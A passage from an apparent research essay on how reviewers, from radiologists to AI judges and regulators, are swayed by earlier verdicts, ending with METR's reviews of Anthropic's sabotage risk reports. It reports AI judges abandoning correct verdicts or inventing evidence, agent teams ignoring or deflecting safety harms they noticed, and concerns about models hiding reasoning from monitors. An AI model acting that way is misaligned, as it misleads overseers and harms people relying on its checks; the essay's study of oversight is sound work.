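Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

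A study published in July 2026 compared each reader's performance with and without a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with the AI marking suspicious areas. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

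The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On those missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times per second without it. This drop was small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them. But this average doesn't show whether they looked in the right place.

The AI's false alarms did less damage than the cancers it left unmarked. Where the AI had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help and only 21% without. The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. The study had only 14 missed cancers, but the readers' results on them are worrying for anyone who samples records that a monitor has passed, because an evaluator who knows that the monitor cleared a record may be more inclined to clear it too.

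False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 with or without the false mark.

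### People who check a chatbot's answers

Radiologists are trained for the task, but overseers of advanced AI may have to check claims on subjects they know little about. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

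In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers the chatbot gave when asked directly. Before the discussion, half of them read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This group moved less towards the chatbot's answer and did better on questions where the chatbot was wrong, but was not significantly more accurate overall.

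The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read the AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received the AI's list of points to investigate. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. In the second wave of recruits, this happened despite a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. This is plausible, but a quick web search on the questions the AI got wrong may also mislead people who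 have never seen its answer.

A comparison group of ten people did the research without any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two outscored all 106 of the others, and two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to prove much. Still, the informed group spent hundreds of hours on research and did no better than if they had copied the AI. This should worry an evaluator who reads a company's conclusion before looking through its files.

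### AI judges who see an earlier verdict

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence themselves, by running code, querying databases and opening files, to find out whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took its majority verdict. They then repeated the process after telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the case and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

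The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent because the expert had supposedly failed it.

Brown and colleagues used other AI models to compare each judge's work with and without the note, which lets us partly separate the two effects. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge did what it did in the database case: it investigated about as thoroughly as it had without the note, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Two other models more often stopped searching early or invented evidence. So a company that uses a Claude judge would gain little by telling it to look harder. The Claude judges abandoned correct conclusions more often in longer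 investigations, though this may be because difficult cases both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

Judges followed the note far more when it claimed a fault was present than when it asked them to check for one, and more when the claim was definite than when it was tentative. They also gave more weight to a supposed expert than to an earlier AI judge. A company that wants its second judge to look in a particular place should therefore ask it to check there without telling it what the first judge concluded.

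Scores and labels can also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a text with a randomly chosen low score that it had supposedly received earlier. Seven of the eight gave lower marks on average than they did without the score, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

They also had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, recheck messages that another classifier had labelled. When the label was wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right one 21.6% of the time if it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% of the time if it could. Seeing the old label thus prevented about half of the corrections. A reviewer assigned to correct a monitor's mistakes is in the same situation. Verdicts on other cases can also influence a reviewer. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes and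 the facts of past cases pushed a model's new decisions in opposite directions.

Warnings had mixed results. A warning to ignore the earlier label removed the loss of accuracy on a second set of messages, but a similar warning didn't reduce the effect of earlier scores on a writing task. Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, false notes then overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. But correct notes also fixed fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

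Suppose the company's judge misses 20 of the 100 violations in the running example, and the laboratory's judge, working alone, would also miss 20%, with misses statistically independent of the company's. If the laboratory's judge is shown the company's verdicts and responds at the rates for Sonnet 4.6, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Works blind | Sees the verdicts | Sees them with a warning |
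|---|---|---|---|
| Violations the laboratory's judge misses | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Violations both judges miss | 4 | 7 | 5 |

When the laboratory's judge sees the company's verdicts, it corrects some of its own mistakes by following them, so its miss rate falls slightly. But it also drops some violations that only it would have caught, and the number that both judges miss rises by about 70%. An evaluator who measured only each judge's accuracy would think that sharing verdicts had helped. The real increase may well be smaller, because these rates come from confident notes attributed to an expert, and because false notes saying that an agent had succeeded usually did less damage than false notes saying that it had failed.

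### When checking is someone else's job

A reviewer can also do less work without seeing another reviewer's verdict, just because others share the task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in bystanders to emergencies, who are less likely to act if they think others could.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in AI agents. In their main test, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. It was impossible to do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model.

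With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

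An AI model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so to notice that it missed patients. Agents that did notice were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. The gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

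Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| One agent is safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager writes a safety specification | Brought teams back to the single-agent range on every model |
| Safety lead only | Worked on three of the five models, uneven on the other two |
| Safety specification only | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
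| Group chat | Partial improvement with the two most capable models |
| Agents review each other's work, or separate reviewers or the manager do | Did not close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| Every agent is personally responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |

The most relevant result for layered oversight is that review failed, because organisations tend to add another reviewer after something goes wrong. Making everyone responsible also failed, and naming one agent worked better in this experiment. The safety specification seems to have worked differently, since it didn't make agents test more but probably made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

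These agents were building a system rather than auditing one, and each had a narrow assignment. Keeping to that assignment can be sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work may cause other problems. The explanation also fits the news recommender less well, because there the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic.

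Something similar could happen with the 100,000 records if everyone in the chain did their own job but nobody read the records the monitor passed. To prevent this, the company could make one person responsible for the whole chain's miss rate and give that person authority to examine any part of it.

### Blind and informed readers in breast screening

Breast screening is a good setting for comparing blind and informed second checks because two people often read the same mammograms. A second reading finds additional cancers even when the second reader doesn't know the first reader's verdict. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The second reading also increased false alarms from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women.

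*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.12 million women in England. Some screening centres hid the first reader's decision from the second and others didn't, and all sent disagreements to a third reader or a group. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't.

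When the first reader saw no need for a recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women, whether or not the second reader knew the first verdict. Nearly all of those women were healthy, so informed readers could have missed more of the few remaining cancers without visibly changing this rate. The number of cancers found is a better indication of whether knowing the verdict had an influence. Second reading and arbitration together raised that number by about 9% over the first reader alone when the second reading was blind and by about 10% when it was informed. English readers therefore show no clear sign of missing more cancers because they knew the first verdict.

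Blind reading was associated with slightly fewer false alarms. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blind and 20.6% when the second reader was informed. But the centres chose their own method, and other differences between them may explain the difference in false alarms. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, which the second reader's blindness could hardly have caused.

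Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison with a larger difference. Blind double reading found 83% of cancers and informed double reading 76%, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, so its results may not apply in England. Both comparisons favour blind reading, but by much less than the laboratory experiments would suggest. One reason is that human first readers are usually right, so following them usually does no harm, whereas Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong.

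### Reasons to show the first verdict

An earlier verdict can direct a reviewer's attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That is efficient if the AI has marked the right places, but it leaves less time for the places it missed. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that their average reading time did not differ significantly, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without.

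Less experienced reviewers may gain more from seeing a first reviewer's findings. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased.

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, make a similar argument for human readers. In the Scottish service they studied, second readers start blind but can choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and the researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. They suggest that newly qualified readers could learn by seeing the first opinion. This is reasonable as training, but an overseer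 shouldn't count a trainee's agreement as a second finding.

Sharing verdicts also saves work on disputes. De Vries and colleagues estimate that a pair of readers with high agreement would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with low agreement. But if the readers agree because one defers to the other, the third reader should have seen some of those cases. Whoever settles a dispute does need both opinions, and the third reader in Scotland sees them.

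A sensible compromise is to have the second reviewer record a verdict blind, then reveal the first verdict and send any disagreement to someone else. The blind verdict has to stay on the record, because writing down a first guess didn't stop Recchia's participants from becoming more confident in wrong answers after they saw the AI's answer. An evaluator could apply the same procedure to the 100,000 records by mixing flagged and unflagged ones and removing the flags before anyone reads them. This wouldn't eliminate diffusion of responsibility, since the readers would still know that a monitor had scanned everything.

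### Months of work and very rare faults

Most of these experiments were short. Dratsch's radiologists read 50 mammograms, and many of the AI judges saw one note about one case. A reviewer who has seen a monitor be right for six months may trust it more than any participant did, or may have learned where it tends to fail. According to AuntMinnie, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, whose editorial accompanied the 2026 eye-tracking study, want research on how these habits change as radiologists gain experience with AI.

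Faults are also far more common in laboratory cases than in real ones. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, whereas screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women in Cooper's data. A reviewer who finds something in every second record will probably stay more alert than one who has found nothing for months.

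Researchers can't easily fix this by making the faults rarer. Suppose seeing the monitor's verdict raises reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 30%. An experiment would need about 300 violations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the running example's rate of one violation per 1,000 records, that means 600,000 records, or 6,000 working days for someone who reads 100 a day. Cancer screening services do read that many cases, but they learn about a missed cancer only if it turns up later. De Vries and colleagues had too few such cancers to compare one pair of readers with another.

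## Working systems in which one check relies on another

Breast screening services, medicines regulators, aviation authorities and accountants all routinely use other people's checks. The faults they look for are real and usually rare, unlike those in most of the experiments. Two of the four cases below seem to have gone well, and the other two ended in disaster.

### An AI score that decides how many people read a mammogram

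In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether an AI system called Transpara could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves.

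The screening service therefore dropped the second reader when the score was lower, but it always kept the first. In the running example, nobody reads the records that the monitor passes, so that company depends on its monitor much more than the Swedish service depended on Transpara.

Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings, to see whether it would have spotted them. One of the four researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. The trial also had a safety check partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that cancer detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. When the software failed to analyse a mammogram,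 which happened 342 times, two readers examined it as usual.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
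| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. But a higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed. To measure that, the researchers had to wait for data on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these results a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

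The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, though Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes it as a reduction. It is safer to conclude that nearly halving the human work did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

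The improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, is harder to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. The extra 65 may include cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later and cancers that would never have caused harm. Either kind would raise the measured sensitivity without reducing interval cancers. The tumour grades are only partly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the other.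 None of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

A more important limit for the question of reliance is that Transpara did two jobs in the trial. It removed the second reader from most mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the first. If dropping the second reader meant that some cancers were missed, the marks may have made up for the loss. MASAI is strong evidence for the two uses combined, but it doesn't show that a low score alone is a safe reason to skip a check. Showing that would take a third group of women, whose radiologists got the scores without the marks.

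The researchers also showed readers the scores, hoping they would look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This deliberately used the reader bias that worries experimenters. Still, the radiologists didn't always follow the AI. They were told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% or so unless the AI was obviously wrong, but recalled only 39% of them.

Each of the women attended one of four sites in south-west Sweden, all using the same make of X-ray machine and the same version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares that version (1.7) with version 2.1 on past screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that upgrades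 has some reason for optimism, but the trial tested only version 1.7.

### Regulators that accept each other's factory inspections

A medicine sold in one country may come from factories in several others, and no regulator can inspect them all often. The World Health Organization encourages regulators to use each other's work. According to its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), this leaves them more time for work nobody else can do for them, such as overseeing local manufacturers.

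The WHO uses "reliance" to mean that a regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's assessment but still makes its own decision and remains accountable for it. For example, a regulator in a hot country might accept a European assessment of a drug's benefits and still refuse the drug because it spoils in the heat. Recognition goes further. The regulator accepts the other's decision in place of its own, so it needs evidence that the other's requirements are good enough to meet its own. In both cases, the regulator should also check that the product is essentially the same one the other regulator assessed.

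The agreement between the US and the EU shows how long it can take to get that evidence. It was signed in 1998 and covered mutual recognition of factory inspections, but the two sides never fully implemented that part. One obstacle, according to *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, was that some EU countries could not show that their inspection systems were comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's). The EU still insisted on a single agreement for all its members.

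In 2014, the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits, in which inspectors from two European countries audit the inspectorate of a third. RAPS (2017), the society for regulatory professionals, reports that the first was an audit of Sweden by the UK and Norway. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the audits used 78 indicators and included watching the national inspectors at work in a drug factory. After observing an audit, the FDA did its own assessment of the audited country, reading samples of inspection reports, inspectors' training records, conflict-of-interest policies and the relevant laws. It required a country to have competent inspectors, enough resources and the power to act on what they found, but not to follow the same procedures as the FDA. The EU assessed the FDA in return.

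The two sides got around the old dispute by making one agreement under which the FDA approved countries one at a time. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the FDA had approved France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and a few others when mutual recognition began in November 2017. It approved Germany only in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, that July. Approval can also be partial. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition of Malta and Slovakia covers only certain kinds of human medicine, and the whole agreement excludes products such as human blood and tissues.

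Despite its name, the mutual recognition agreement works more like reliance. The FDA uses the facts in a European inspection report but decides for itself what to do about them, and either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory. However, since July 2019, EU importers have not had to retest human medicines from the US if the manufacturer tested them there and certified each batch.

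*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes how much the FDA uses the agreement. European inspectors' reports on factories in their own countries replaced about 100 FDA inspections in 2019 and almost 200 in 2023, when the FDA carried out 1,065 of its own. The agency doesn't accept every report. Factories in India and China often have separate production lines for the European and American markets, so a European inspector may have looked at the wrong line. Sunscreen is a drug in the US but a cosmetic in Europe, so European drug inspections may not cover it. The FDA also does its own inspection when it has a tip from a confidential informant. One regulator outside the agreement sent a three-page report with too little detail to use.

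The FDA has been more cautious about inspections in third countries. In November 2020, it accepted such inspections as full substitutes for its own from only 19 of 28 European regulators, RAPS reported. The EU ran a pilot before allowing similar reliance on FDA inspections outside the US in October 2025, and its national regulators still decide case by case. India and China, which have nearly 40% of the foreign factories supplying the US, have no such agreement with the FDA. Officials told GAO that the two countries' capacity to oversee their own factories was an obstacle.

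This case is good evidence that two organisations can examine each other before relying on each other's findings, and can limit their reliance to what they have examined. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting inspections are accurate, because the number of reports the FDA has used does not measure how many defects the European inspectors missed. The FDA also has a reason to judge those inspectors generously, since it is short of inspectors itself and did 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019.

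The FDA could measure this. In 2019, about 13% of its inspections found problems serious enough to justify regulatory action, so serious problems are not especially rare. It could draw 30 of the 200 factories at random and send its own inspectors along with the Europeans. If the FDA's inspectors found no serious problem that the Europeans had missed, the FDA could be about 95% confident that the Europeans miss one at fewer than one factory in ten. The joint visit matters because, as the FDA points out, an inspection is a snapshot, and two good inspectors who come on different days may see different things.

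### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer to make findings on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that made these findings, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and largely chose them. The FAA decided which parts of the work to keep and handed over more as the project went on. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it had delegated 79 of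 the 91 certification plans.

The FAA had approved the Boeing unit in advance and had years of experience with it. The trouble with MCAS came mostly from a later change to its design. Boeing originally designed the program to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of sensor agreed, and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let a single sensor trigger it. The program could also act again after the pilot had corrected it.

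Boeing concluded that the new version was no more dangerous and did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known about it. The FAA was therefore relying on an assessment of a much weaker program than the one Boeing installed.

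The assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but US accident investigators found that the test had not simulated a failed sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency.

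A panel from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in touch with each other, so few people could see its significance. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have asked for a closer review if they had known the details. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the two.

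Delegation also has defenders. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool that the FAA should improve, not abandon. The FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Manufacturers also know their aircraft better than any regulator can. The safety record under delegation was excellent, with only one passenger death in accidents on large US passenger airlines between March 2009 and the first MAX crash.

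The argument about cost and expertise is persuasive, but the safety record is weaker evidence because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it.

Ending delegation might not have prevented the crashes either. The FAA had not delegated the decision about pilot training, but still got it wrong because it relied on information from Boeing. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unfixed MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash happened about three months after that estimate.

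The case shows how a finding can go out of date without the people relying on it noticing. We can't tell from it how often delegation fails, because the FAA delegates very many findings and nobody has reported on the correct ones. Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a law in December 2020, which requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

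### Parmalat and the forged bank letter

Parmalat, the Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. Its financial statements had recorded about €3.95 billion held by Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, in a Bank of America account that did not exist.

Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited the whole Parmalat group until 1999, when an Italian law meant to bring in a fresh view required the company to change its auditor. Deloitte's Italian firm took over as the main auditor, but Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, where the false money was. Prosecutors alleged that Parmalat's managers had deliberately used Bonlat to keep the fraud away from the new auditor.

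Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's audit of Bonlat, and Grant Thornton relied on a letter, forged by Parmalat employees, in which Bank of America appeared to confirm Bonlat's balance. The request for confirmation had reportedly gone through Parmalat, which gave its employees the chance to supply the answer. The apparent support from two audit firms and a bank therefore all came from the company under audit.

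Reperformance would not have helped much here. If Deloitte had gone through Grant Thornton's files, it would have found the same letter and probably reached the same conclusion. Deloitte needed to write to the bank directly, at an address it had found independently. When Bank of America was finally asked, it said the letter was false, and Parmalat collapsed within days. Its net debts turned out to be about €14 billion, roughly eight times what it had reported.

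In Deloitte's defence, the rules allowed it to use another firm's audit, and Grant Thornton was an established firm that knew the group well. Deloitte also helped expose the fraud when it refused, in autumn 2003, to vouch for the value of a different Cayman investment. In 2007 it settled Parmalat's claims for $149 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The Parmalat fraud shows that several apparently separate layers of assurance can depend on a single forged document. Its lesson for supervising other auditors is less clear. Prosecutors accused two Grant Thornton partners of helping with the fraud, and if they were right, closer supervision would have had to overcome deception by the other auditor as well as by the client. The case influenced the international rules on group audits, but one fraud isn't enough evidence to judge how well those rules work.

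### Comparing the four cases

| | Who tested the relied-on party first? | Did the finding still apply? | Who saw the original evidence? | Did anyone track outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Researchers, on old mammograms and then in the trial | Yes, the AI version stayed the same | At least one radiologist for every mammogram | Yes, by counting interval cancers |
| Factory inspections | The FDA and the EU assessed each other | The FDA decides for each report | The foreign inspectors, though the FDA can question them or inspect | Partly, with no count of missed defects |
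| 737 MAX | The FAA approved Boeing's unit | No, Boeing changed MCAS | Mainly Boeing, with fragments reaching the FAA | Yes after the first crash, but the aircraft kept flying |
| Parmalat | Deloitte apparently relied largely on reputation | The balance was false from the start | Neither auditor saw genuine bank evidence | Not effectively, until the cash ran out |

Testing the other party in advance looks necessary but not sufficient. Boeing's engineers would have passed almost any test of competence in 2012, but that would not have revealed a change they made in 2016. Grant Thornton's staff could have been excellent at checking invoices and still accepted a forged letter. The FAA needed a rule that forced Boeing to reopen the assessment when MCAS changed, and Deloitte needed direct contact with the bank. Both would have taken very little effort compared with repeating all the work.

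An AI evaluator can copy both measures by requiring the company to report changes and by taking some records directly from the servers that produced them instead of from a folder the company prepared.

These lessons come from a biased sample, however. People know about the 737 MAX and Parmalat because they failed so badly, and investigators then looked for everything that had gone wrong. Suppose inquiries into ten failures found that nine of the organisations had no rule for rechecking a finding after a change. If 90% of the organisations that never failed also had no such rule, we would have no evidence that lacking one affects the risk of failure. To learn which safeguards matter, we would also need to examine ordinary cases of reliance, including those where nothing went wrong.

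The apparent successes, by contrast, may be overstated. Factory inspections may look reliable partly because a missed defect often harms nobody, or harms patients in ways that no one traces back to the factory. Of the four systems, only MASAI had both a randomly chosen comparison group and a follow-up that could reveal misses, so only its results can be used to estimate how much relying on another check helped or hurt.

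An AI company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning its agents' records to one reviewer or two. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, but a missed break-in may never be discovered. The company would therefore also need to plant faults in the records or recheck a large random sample of them to learn what its reviewers had missed.

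## How outside evaluators have relied on AI companies' own findings

Outside evaluators of AI companies have a much shorter record than radiologists or aviation inspectors, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in detail what an evaluator accepted and what it checked. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger of a certain kind. METR reviewed these reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low or very low, but often for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's evidence.

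### October 2025: a checklist and one interview

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had argued posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the data that the company uses to train its successors. Anthropic thought its models were too unreliable at long tasks to manage this and couldn't hide their reasoning while doing anything complicated.

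METR received unredacted drafts of the report, samples of test data and some internal documents. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to make in its analysis. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Another was that nobody knew of any reason the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, would look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic filled in the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

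These answers were Anthropic's own claims, and METR looked for a way to test them. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, since they might contradict a false one. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who didn't substantially contradict the checklist. That is a weak test, because if one in five knowledgeable employees were aware of a false answer, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

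At least one answer turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less informative to anyone who reads it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted this revision without running any tests, but it relied on Anthropic to investigate, and a company that preferred not to know could have repeated its first answer.

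To judge how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, METR used Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model, adjusted for better algorithms. METR couldn't verify these estimates directly.

METR also did not measure the miss rate of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic shared some evidence of their accuracy, and METR considered running them on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the recorded behaviour didn't closely match what the monitors were looking for. That seems reasonable, but it left METR relying on the company's evidence. METR recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on incidents people had found, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It wasn't impressed by earlier audits of such models, because the planted behaviours were so broad and common that it would have been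 surprising if the auditors had missed them.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. METR's largest remaining disagreement was over the possibility that Opus 4 had bad intentions it never needed to write down. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. So even this first review relied partly on the model being too weak to do much harm.

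### March and May 2026: agreement for other reasons

The next report covered sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). This time, METR mainly doubted the alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits Anthropic uses to look for harmful tendencies in a model. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more of the same kind.

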